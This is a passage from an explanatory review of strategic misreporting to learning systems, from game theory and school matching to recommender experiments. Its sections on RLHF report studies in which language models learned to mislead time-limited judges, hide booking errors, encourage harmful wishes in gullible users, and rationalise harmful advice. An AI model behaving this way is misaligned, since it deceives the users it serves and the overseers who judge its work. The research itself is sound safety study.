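Those followers choose from a fixed list of types to imitate. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower imitate any payoffs. One of its examples amounts to a firm that offers a contractor a share of a $100 project. She has another offer worth $10, and if the firm knew this, it would pay her $10. But the firm has to learn that offer's value from the shares she turns down, so if she refuses everything below $90, it pays her $90.

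The main theorem is that a follower can always compute the best payoffs to imitate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. The fake payoffs may leave the leader with several equally good strategies, only one of which suits the follower. The follower can avoid this by imitating slightly different payoffs that make the leader's best strategy unique, at an arbitrarily small loss to herself.

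The follower cannot lower the leader's payoff below its maximin value by lying. This value is what the leader could guarantee even if the follower always gave the most harmful response. It gives the firm no protection in the contractor example, because the contractor could refuse every offer and leave the firm with nothing.

A leader cannot treat consistent responses as evidence that a follower is honest. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower's best lie that fits some fixed set of payoffs is as good for her as her best lie of any kind. A contractor who accepted $90 but refused $95 would reveal that she was lying, since no outside offer could explain both responses, but she loses nothing by avoiding such contradictions.

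Under these theorems, the liar has the advantage because the leader's calculation is much harder. However, hardness results concern the worst case, and the ranger's problem took only a few lines of arithmetic. The liar also needs to know the leader's payoffs. A contractor who wrongly thought the project was worth $200 might hold out for $150 and get only her other offer.

### When the principal never sees the agent's rewards

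Clinics sometimes pay patients to take their medicine. A clinic can see whether a patient takes her tablets, but not how much the side effects and inconvenience bother her. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a principal that, like the clinic, sees an agent's actions but not her rewards. In each round, the principal offers a payment for each possible action, and the agent picks the action for which the payment plus her own reward is highest.

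Each choice rules out some possible rewards. If a patient takes her tablets for $5 but not for $4, skipping them must be worth between $4 and $5 more to her than taking them. The principal's estimate is any set of rewards that fits every choice so far.

The algorithm first pays enough to see each action once. Then, in round t, it makes a random offer with probability m/t, where m is a constant, to narrow down its estimate. In the other rounds, it picks the action that looks most profitable, calculates the smallest payment that should secure it, and adds a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong.

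Researchers judge such methods by regret, which here is the total the principal loses compared with one that knew all the average rewards from the start. Dogan and colleagues state that regret over T rounds grows no faster than √(T log T). That bound looks too low for the algorithm as printed. With m = 4 and four actions, the principal would make only about 25 random offers in 2,100 rounds. The safety margin shrinks only as the principal makes more random offers, so adding it to nearly every payment should add far more than √(T log T) to the regret in the long run.

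Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, study agents who are still learning what each action is worth to them. One of their examples is a company that rents battery capacity to an electricity utility. Such an agent sometimes picks the wrong action, so any one set of rewards may not fit all her choices. The principal looks for the rewards that conflict with her choices by the smallest total amount. The principal must keep experimenting more often than she does, and can't learn her rewards until she has mostly learned them herself.

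Allowing for honest mistakes makes learning much slower. The regret grows roughly as T^(11/12), assuming that the agent's chance of a wrong choice falls about as fast as 1/√t. Cutting the average loss per round to a tenth would take 100 times as many rounds if regret grew as √T, but it takes a trillion times as many when regret grows as T^(11/12). Allowing for mistakes may also make a dishonest agent harder to detect, since the principal can no longer treat an inconsistent choice as a sign of pretence.

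### Information rent

Neither method can tell whether the agent is acting on her real rewards. Dogan and colleagues give an example with three actions:

| Action | Real worth to the agent | Worth she pretends | Worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.5 | 2 |

An honest agent picks action 2 without payment, which gives her 4 and the principal 8. If she acts from the start as if action 3 were worth 9.5 to her, the principal has to pay her 5.5 to pick action 2. Her total rises to 9.5, and the principal keeps 2.5, which is still better than the 2 it would get from action 3. While the principal is experimenting, she may sometimes have to pick action 3 to stay consistent, but she loses only 1 each time if neither action carries a payment.

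Economists call what an agent gains from her private information an information rent. Some rent is unavoidable when a principal has to rely on what agents reveal, and Dogan and colleagues argue that a principal with no other information about the agent's rewards cannot stop her from inflating that rent. This can happen even when regret is low, because regret is measured against a principal that knows the rewards the agent acts on. In this example, regret could be close to zero while the principal loses 5.5 in every round compared with an honest agent.

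To exploit this fully, the agent must know what the actions are worth to the principal. If she acted as if action 3 were worth 11, the principal would have to pay 7 for action 2 and would keep only 1. It would pay nothing instead, leaving her with action 3 and no payment. Dogan and colleagues expect most real agents to know too little to extract the maximum. That seems plausible for patients, but less so for an energy company that deals with the same utility every day.

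They also suggest that a principal might avoid the extra rent if it knew the three values but not which action had which value. With their payment rule, this would only partly help, because the agent could still act as if action 2 were worth 0 and action 3 were worth 4, and collect a payment of 4.

### Making lies pay off too late

An agent who discounts the future has less reason to keep up a pretence, and *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) builds a method on this. In its setting, the agent can misreport her private information and also take actions the learner can't see. Suppose a platform gives a freelancer one job a day, and each day she is fresh, tired or distracted, at random. This is her type for the day. The platform announces a lottery over kinds of job for each type she could report, asks for her type, and draws a job from the matching lottery. She then chooses how to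 do the job, and the platform can't see her choice.

The platform sees only its own earnings. At the start, it doesn't know her rewards, its average earnings from each kind of job, how often each type occurs or how patient she is. She knows all of this and the platform's algorithm.

The first step is to delay the use of data. The platform commits to ignoring today's answer for the next ℓ days, during which it either keeps the same lotteries or hands out jobs at random. A lie can then bring her nothing beyond today's job until the delay is over, by which time she gives the gain little weight. If her rewards lie between −B and B and she discounts each day by γ, she will never accept a loss today of more than

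2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

because no lie could earn back more than that later.

Delay could also deter the agent who pretended that action 3 was worth 9.5, if she discounted the future. Suppose that a single false choice would lower her immediate payoff by 1 but permanently fool the principal, earning her 5.5 in every later round. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 38 rounds is enough to make the lie unprofitable. But delay works only when lying lowers the agent's immediate payoff. An agent who is indifferent between the lotteries will lie for even a tiny future gain, so the platform must also choose lotteries that make honesty strictly better.

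### Finding preferences by halving

The platform still has to learn what the freelancer prefers on each type of day. Only relative preferences matter, so Wu and colleagues subtract the average from her values for the jobs and rescale the result to a standard length. With three kinds of job, a single angle on a circle then describes her preferences on each type of day. Suppose the angles are 40° when she is fresh, 75° when she is tired and 200° when she is distracted.

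A sector test checks whether any of these angles lies in a given slice of the circle. The platform offers her three lotteries, each giving every job nearly equal odds but tilted slightly in a different direction. One tilt points to the middle of the slice, and the other two point one slice-width to either side. A tilt towards angle ω is worth an amount proportional to cos(α − ω) to someone whose preferences have angle α, so she picks the tilt closest to her own angle. If she ever picks the middle one, the slice contains one of her angles. The platform repeats the offer for many days so that every type can turn up.

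It begins with two half-circles, and both pass the test here. It cuts each in half and tests again, which leaves 0–90° and 180–270°. The next cut leaves 0–45°, 45–90° and 180–225°, one slice for each type. Ten more cuts would narrow each slice to about 0.04°. Because her answers are only choices from a menu, the platform never finds out which angle belongs to her tired days, but it can design good lotteries without knowing this.

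With four kinds of job, each type's preferences are a point on a sphere, described by two angles, like longitude and latitude. The algorithm has to work out which longitude goes with which latitude, so it finds all the longitudes first, then fixes one and searches for its matching latitude. A type that it has already located might pick the middle lottery and interfere with the test, so the menu also includes a lottery that suits that type better. More kinds of job add more angles, which the algorithm finds and matches one at a time.

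### Caution about honesty, optimism about earnings

Once the platform has estimated the agent's preferences, it looks for the lotteries that earn it the most. It considers only lotteries that would make honesty strictly best for the agent under every set of preferences within the margin of error. Among these, it picks the ones that could earn the most, given past results.

The platform can safely be optimistic about earnings because it sees what it earns. If some lotteries earn less than expected, it lowers its estimate and tries others. Nothing would correct it if it were too optimistic about honesty, because a lie looks just like an honest answer and would distort its later estimates. The platform keeps each set of lotteries for a block of days one day longer than the delay, and learns only from the first day of each block.

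Wu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most a constant times √T (log T)³. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, as it did for Hao and Duan's navigation service. The benchmark is the best the platform could do if it knew everything except the agent's type each day and she thought only of the present. By the revelation principle, a mechanism in which she reports honestly achieves this, so the benchmark already accounts for the rent she earns from knowing her type.

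The logarithms add a lot to the bound. Even with a constant of 1, the bound does not fall below one unit per round until about 25 million rounds, and the actual constant grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm as written would spend 70% of a run of about 168,000 rounds estimating preferences, and about 4% of a run of 200 million. The theorem shows that learning from such an agent is possible in principle, but it comes with no experiments and would be of little use for a freelancer who works 250 days a year.

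### What the guarantee depends on

The platform has to be more patient than the agent. It loses nothing by waiting, while she discounts every day of delay. With B = 1, these are the delays that bring the limit on her sacrifice below 0.1:

| γ | Rounds of delay |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 757 |
| 0.999 | 9,899 |

Someone who makes one choice a day and discounts the future by 5% a year has a γ of about 0.99986, which would require a delay of about 230 years. The formula is pessimistic because it allows for a lie that turns every later round from the worst possible into the best. Still, it suggests that delay works for agents who care about the next few rounds, but not for people who expect to use a service for years. As γ approaches 1, the limit grows without bound. This doesn't rule out another method that could handle a fully patient agent, but in the licence example such a customer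 had every reason to refuse.

The algorithm doesn't know γ, so it lengthens the delay as the planned number of rounds grows. In the run of 200 million rounds, the delay is 196. With γ = 0.99, the limit on her sacrifice would still be about 28, but she can't lose more than 2 in any single round, so the guarantee would apply only to much longer runs.

The number of types must also be fixed and finite, and each type must occur often enough. If her preferences could point in any direction, every slice would pass the test and halving would narrow nothing down. A test can also miss a rare type. In the run of 168,000 rounds, each sector test lasts 2,401 rounds, so a type that occurs once in 10,000 rounds would be absent from 79% of tests. Wu and colleagues leave continuous types to future work.

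The linear structure comes from assuming that the agent values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. An agent who dislikes uncertainty or wants variety from day to day breaks this assumption, and her choice would no longer reveal the nearest angle. Noise may be a worse problem in practice. A slice passes the test if she picks the middle lottery even once, so an agent who picked it by mistake once in 1,000 rounds would make an empty slice pass 91% of the time. The lotteries in a test are also nearly identical, so she loses little by choosing the wrong one, and students in experiments by Danz and colleagues often gave false answers when doing so cost them only a few cents.

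Finally, the agent has to believe that the platform will keep its promise to ignore recent data. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a principal that makes no commitments and faces an agent who learns from experience and has no private information. This principal can manipulate an agent who uses some common learning rules by changing its strategy over time. It gains almost nothing in the long run if the agent's rule ensures that, in hindsight, she could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another.

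## Controlled experiments with people and with trained models

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether real people do anything like the modeled customer who turns down a good price this month to get a better one next month. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, they built a music player and varied what listeners believed about the software behind it.

### The music player

A naive listener does whatever she enjoys most with the current song. A strategic listener also considers how her choice will affect what the recommender plays later. The naive listener's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on how she thinks the recommender learns, or on whether she thinks it will ever recommend anything to her. If changing either belief changes what people do while the songs stay the same, some of them are not naive.

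Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after dropping those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The software drew the songs at random from 196 hits, so listeners' actions did not affect which songs it chose.

Half the participants read that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the researchers wanted to learn what people in general like. In the first session, everyone had instructions to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, a third of them read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, a third read that it would pay more attention to how long they listened, and a third got no new information. The average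 differences were:

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks, such as pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likes matter" against no information | +2.9 | Not significant | Not significant |
| "Listening time matters" against no information | −3.0 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Recommendations promised against not promised | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

People who read that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who read that listening time mattered rated 6.4. Cen and colleagues report a ratio of 1.9 in their abstract, but these averages give 1.8. People who expected recommendations also spent about a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to rate more music.

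Participants in experiments often do what they think the researcher wants, and telling someone that likes matter comes close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains the results. Each participant saw only one version of the promise about recommendations, which made it hard to guess the purpose of the comparison. The promise increased even clicks that no instruction mentioned. People who read about listening time used fewer likes, though their instructions didn't mention likes. The promise also added 5.6 fast skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people, who instead used the other buttons more.

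The first reason is convincing. The second is weaker, since someone who watches her own listening time to please the researcher might forget about the like button. The third depends mostly on the fast skips, because the age differences in likes and other clicks were not statistically significant.

In theory, a listener who expects no recommendations has nothing to gain by adapting to the algorithm, so the information should have mattered mainly to people who expected some. Cen and colleagues found no significant sign of this, which they call surprising. Participants may have been following habits they formed on Spotify. Those who expected no recommendations may also have wanted to give the researchers an accurate picture of popular taste.

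The experiment counted ratings but couldn't check whether they were true. Someone who starts pressing "like" on songs she enjoys, because she has read that the button matters, is giving more honest information than before. But a platform that read ratings as interest would conclude that one group cared almost twice as much as the other about the same random mix of songs. Cen and colleagues warn that platforms could make a similar mistake when they test a new algorithm, since likes may go up because users are unhappy with the recommendations and are trying to change them.

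The evidence of false ratings comes from a survey after the sessions. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Another deliberately likes and dislikes the wrong videos on YouTube so that the site won't recommend only one kind. Others hide interests by using private browsing or several accounts. About 47% of the answers described deliberately shaping recommendations in daily life, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear.

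These percentages are rough. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to hear similar ones, which may have prompted people to agree.

The design isolates the effect of beliefs because the music never responded to anyone. For the same reason, it can't show whether steering works or whether people keep steering for months. Real users have to guess how an algorithm learns, while these participants could read how it learns on the screen. But real users have more to gain. Among people who used music services more than once a week, the promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among the rest.

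### Later tests outside the laboratory

No one seems to have repeated the music-player experiment directly. Some later work asks people about their habits instead. For example, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) puts the questions both to people and to language models that imitate them. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who followed and shared accounts partly to change what other people saw, because they thought the platform was suppressing marginalised groups.

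*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a working platform. A temporary content-moderation campaign, meant to promote a social good, changed what users did. The recommender learned from the changed behaviour and rearranged their feeds. As a side effect, users remained more engaged after the campaign had ended.

This experiment has real users and a long horizon, which the music player lacked. It shows that a recommender can mistake a passing influence for a taste and act on that mistake for a long time. But it tests only how the recommender responds to unusual behaviour, not whether any user meant to steer it.

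### Paying to teach a machine fairness

Giving a rating in the music player took people a click. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people would give up money to influence a learner. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, both get nothing.

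In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers to split $10, half from an AI and half from other people. About half the participants read that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3, than the control group did. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

People training an AI could have rejected unfair offers for their own benefit, since an AI that had learned fairness might make them better offers later. The second experiment, with 339 recruits, therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and did not differ significantly from people training an AI they would face themselves.

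Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues cite evidence that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if more money were involved. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not, so some of the difference may come from a feeling of being watched.

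Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to their university, WashU. When they invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI before still behaved as if they were training one. A developer therefore can't count on recovering people's ordinary preferences by turning off the learning and asking again.

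It is less clear that this behavior is strategic. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from others. A participant who wanted money for herself should have accepted low offers, because doing so would have paid her immediately and taught the AI to accept her own low offers later. Participants instead rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

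If that is right, these people, unlike the poachers and contractors in game theory, weren't looking for the most profitable lie, so a mechanism that makes lying unprofitable might not change their answers. But the evidence comes from one game with tiny payments, and a company negotiating over electricity prices would presumably calculate which lie was most profitable.

### Judges with a time limit

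Other experiments test what a model learns from feedback that misses part of the truth. In theory, training on such feedback can select for deceptive inflation, where the work is worse but looks better. Wen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 2024, using two small models. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs.

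During training, automatic rewards took the place of human ratings. For the stories, the reward came from a model that imitated human judgements. One version had learned from people judging this kind of answer, and a more general version had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. For the programs, Wen and colleagues first watched people check code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

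Then people judged the results. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a story, with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Wen and colleagues looked at the cases where the model was wrong both times:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training | Judges whose error rate rose |
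|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Judges' overall approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the trained models' work, though it was hardly more often correct. Laziness doesn't explain this, since the judges used their full three minutes on the stories before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. With only ten students, the increase in errors on programs was barely statistically significant.

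The trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. One answer about a story supported the wrong option with invented statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. Before training, the model had sometimes argued for one option and then switched to defending the other. Programs written by the trained model were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a judge wrote.

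Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. To detect the problem, they adapted a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method is almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately built to write bad code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment.

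### The missing stories

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model in training received fewer than 500 tokens of each. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story.

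Under these conditions, the model could raise its score only by sounding convincing, not by answering correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter for about 98% of the questions, regardless of the story.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original set-up it had fallen slightly as the reward went up. When they tested the newer model with the stories missing again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

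Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check it. The second argument has some merit, because a judge would have to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish one of these stories in three minutes. But a judge who has the story can at least look up a quotation in it, unlike the reward models.

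The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. People did approve more wrong answers from these models, so training on a reward computed without access to the truth can produce work that misleads judges who have some access to it. The story experiments do not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when a correct answer can earn a higher reward.

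### Simulated users

Chandna and colleagues worry more about feedback from users than about feedback from paid raters. User feedback played a part in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had already helped to run an experiment on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had language models play the users of a chatbot and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made replies like the popular ones more likely and replies like the unpopular ones less likely, and then the cycle began again with the new chatbot. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

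| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Hearing no mention of an error | To claim success, or to talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as starting to smoke | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the dangers |
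| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking task comes closest to the theory of partial observability. The booking software returns an error that the user can't see, much as the rater in the CUDA example couldn't see a suppressed error message. The user tends to react badly if the chatbot mentions the error, so training favours hiding it.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B. Its earlier safety training had made it almost entirely harmless in most of these situations, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too. The study doesn't show how today's much stronger models would respond.

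The experiment also does not show how many real users would reward such behaviour. The researchers set up the simulated users to reward it, and Williams and colleagues admit that the feedback in the advice task is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. With up to ten, training became too unstable to reveal much, so the experiment provides little evidence about manipulation that builds up slowly.

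### What two per cent can do

Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of users gullible in the conversations about personal problems, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot received background notes with some information about each user's character. It learned to encourage harmful wishes in the gullible users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading when the proportion of gullible users was even smaller, and it did not depend on notes that described these users as gullible.

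A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose encouraging a harmful wish earns 1 point from a gullible user and loses 1 from anyone else, and sound advice does the reverse. A chatbot that must treat everyone alike averages 0.96 by giving sound advice and −0.96 by encouraging harm. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can average 1 by giving each group the response it rewards. The extra 0.04 is small, but nothing in the feedback offsets it.

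Rules like the median and majority voting protect people from a small group because everyone shares one decision. But a chatbot makes a separate decision for each user, so the other 98% of users can't outvote the gullible 2%.

Gullible users are not dishonest, but Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering among the reasons feedback might reward harmful replies. A thumbs-up does not record the user's motive, so if a malicious 2% of users clicked exactly as the gullible ones did, they would produce the same training data and the same chatbot. The damage would fall mainly on people whose conversations resemble those of the malicious group. To change how the chatbot treats everyone, the group would have to outweigh the feedback of the other 98%, and this experiment does not measure how large it would need to be.

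In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. According to Treiman and colleagues, users deliberately trained it to be racist and sexist, and the account had to close within 16 hours. The episode shows that users will change a chatbot for everyone, but without a controlled comparison we can't tell how many users it took.

### Remedies that moved the problem

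Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems. But they improved the chatbot's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

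These tests were poor at detecting the behaviour. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when 2% of the users were gullible, the scores matched the original model's. A test can't trigger the behaviour unless it includes something resembling a gullible user.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful replies before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched to a different form of deception. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This is harder to catch because the same question would sometimes be good advice.

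Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues had it write private reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They suspect that training taught it to rationalise whatever earned a thumbs-up, and they caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which is to show raters a simulation of what happens after the assistant's reply and only then ask for their judgement. Suppose a rater compares a false report of a successful booking, which she values at 1, with an admission of failure, which she values at 0. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she prefers the false report 73% of the time. If she first sees a simulation of the traveller arriving at the airport without a ticket, and values that outcome at −2, she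 prefers the false report only 12% of the time.

*RLHS* proves that as the simulation extends further into the future, the choices of raters who follow this formula come arbitrarily close to those of a rater who could see all the consequences. Standard RLHF is the case with no simulated steps. The paper also reports that hindsight helped in experiments. But the rater's belief is now only as accurate as the simulation, which has to get the airport scene right. A short simulation would reveal a missing ticket, which shows up within days. Bad advice about smoking can take decades to do its damage, and if the simulation stopped after a pleasant first month, the rater would still favour the chatbot that left out the dangers.

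## Records of deployed systems

Boston's school officials had no record of what families wanted except the lists that families sent in. Until 2005, the city used these lists to assign children to public schools under a rule that tried to give as many as possible their first choice. Each family ranked up to five schools. A computer first assigned places using only first choices. It filled each school in order of priority, which favoured children who had a sibling there or lived nearby, and a lottery broke ties. Those places were final. The computer then assigned the remaining children to the remaining places using their second choices, and so on down the lists.

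Suppose three schools have one place each and three children apply:

| Child | True order of preference | Has first priority at |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Birch |
| Noah | Ash, Cedar, Birch | Ash and Cedar |
| Omar | Birch, Cedar, Ash | None |

If all three families are honest, Noah gets Ash, and Omar gets Birch because nobody else listed it first. Birch is then full when the computer reaches Mia's second choice, so she gets Cedar, her last choice. If her family had falsely listed Birch first, her priority would have got her in.

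The city's replacement, deferred acceptance, keeps every place provisional until the end. Mia applies to Ash and loses to Noah. She then applies to Birch, where her priority lets her displace Omar, and he moves on to Cedar. Applying to Ash first doesn't hurt her chances at Birch, which is why this rule is strategyproof for students.

### What Boston's lists showed

In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) describe how they argued for the change to officials who at first doubted that parents misreported their preferences. Asked for the most popular elementary school, the officials named the Lyndon. Asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, they said of course not, because a child without priority couldn't get in.

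The city's guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance at their "first choice". A parents' group taught its members to rank a safe school second if they ranked a popular one first. Families' rankings fit this advice. In 2001–02, 151 families ranked the Lyndon, which had 50 places, first, but only 45 ranked it second.

A drop like that doesn't prove that any particular family misreported, since some schools may appeal strongly to a few people and hardly at all to others. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore counted a choice that is a mistake whatever a family wants. If more families rank a school first than it has places, it fills up in the first round. Anyone who ranks it second can't get in, and wastes a round in which other schools are filling. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19%) ranked two such schools first and second, and 782 of these ended up with no school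 from their list. The researchers reran the assignment and found that 63 of the 782 would have got a school they had listed if they had deleted their second choice.

These 63 students are only 0.4% of the total, and the rerun failed to reproduce 6–8% of the real assignments. But the figure is meant as a lower bound, because it leaves out families who gave up on a favourite school without trying for it and those who could have done better with some other list. The mistake was also more common at schools that took children from the whole city, whose applicants had no neighbourhood parents' group to warn them. An important argument in the city's decision was that parents who knew the system gained at the expense of those who didn't. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that the school committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance on 20 July 2005.

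Under the old rule, 77–86% of students got the school they listed first. A learner that treated the lists as true preferences would have inferred that most families were getting the school they most wanted.

### Harvard's course draft

Every year, about 900 second-year students at Harvard Business School need ten elective courses each. Each student submits a ranking. A computer then goes through the students in random order, picking one course for each, and reverses the order in every later round. Suppose a student's favourite is a seminar that never fills, and her second choice is a famous course that fills in the first round. If she ranks them honestly, her first pick goes to the seminar and she loses the famous course. If she swaps them in her ranking, she has a good chance of getting both.

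*The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010) uses a separate survey of students' preferences, which Boston lacked. In May 2005, the school asked students to name their five favourite courses, and 460 did. The paper compares these answers with the rankings that counted, which students submitted in July, after the school had held a trial run and told them which courses had filled. Of 47 courses that hadn't filled, 26 were significantly less in demand in July than in May, and none were more in demand. Of the 12 most oversubscribed courses, 7 were more in demand and none less.

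A third poll the following January, when rankings no longer affected anything, suggests that students hadn't simply talked each other into liking the popular courses. Only 16% of courses differed significantly from May, compared with 49% in July. The January poll had just 163 respondents, so it would have missed some real changes, but the link with popularity also disappeared. The May poll is also an imperfect record of students' true preferences, because the school used it to adjust some class sizes, which gave students a small reason to name courses they feared would fill.

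Budish and Cantillon then simulated the draft with the students' true preferences, as far as they could reconstruct them, and with the July rankings. They also simulated random serial dictatorship, a strategyproof rule in which the first student in a random order takes all ten of her courses before the second student takes any:

| Rule and rankings | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of a student's courses (5.5 is ideal) |
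|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest rankings | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, actual rankings | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

Misreporting hurt the students, but the strategyproof rule would have hurt them more. Budish and Cantillon attribute this to what they call callousness. Suppose Ivy and Jack need two courses each, and four courses have one seat each. Ivy values law at 10, finance at 6, and the other two at 5 each. Jack's values are the same with law and finance swapped. In an honest draft, each gets their favourite and one of the other two, for a total of 15. Under the dictatorship, whoever goes first takes both law and finance, worth 16, and leaves the other student with 10. Each is equally likely to go first, so each can expect 13. The first student gains 1 by taking the second's favourite, while the second loses 5.

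Boston didn't face this choice because a child needs only one school. When people need several items and can't pay, dictatorships are essentially the only strategyproof rules that leave no worthwhile trades undone. Unlike the calculations by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the Harvard records can also be used to estimate how much harm the lies did.

The published version, Budish and Cantillon (2012), also finds the draft better than the dictatorship, and proposes a new draft that reduces the harm from misreporting. Students report their true preferences to a computer, which computes the best misreport for each of them, much as in the revelation principle. In simulations, the new draft's results fell between those of honest play and actual play in the old draft.

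### Misreporting when honesty is best

Some applicants misreport their preferences even when the matching rule is strategyproof. Israel's graduate programmes in psychology adopted a central match in 2014, which Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer designed to be strategyproof for applicants (*Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match*, 2017). An applicant can rank the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2020) found that applicants often ranked the unfunded place above the funded one. An applicant who does this will get the unfunded place even if the programme would have funded her. In a survey, fewer applicants admitted to such an obvious misreport than had made one.

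The American match between medical graduates and hospitals is the best-known system of this kind. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave a similar matching task, for money, to 1,714 medical students who had just been through the match, and 23% misreported. In several earlier laboratory experiments with deferred acceptance, between 19% and 45% of lists didn't rank the options by how much they paid, so recent experience of the real match seems to have helped little, if at all.

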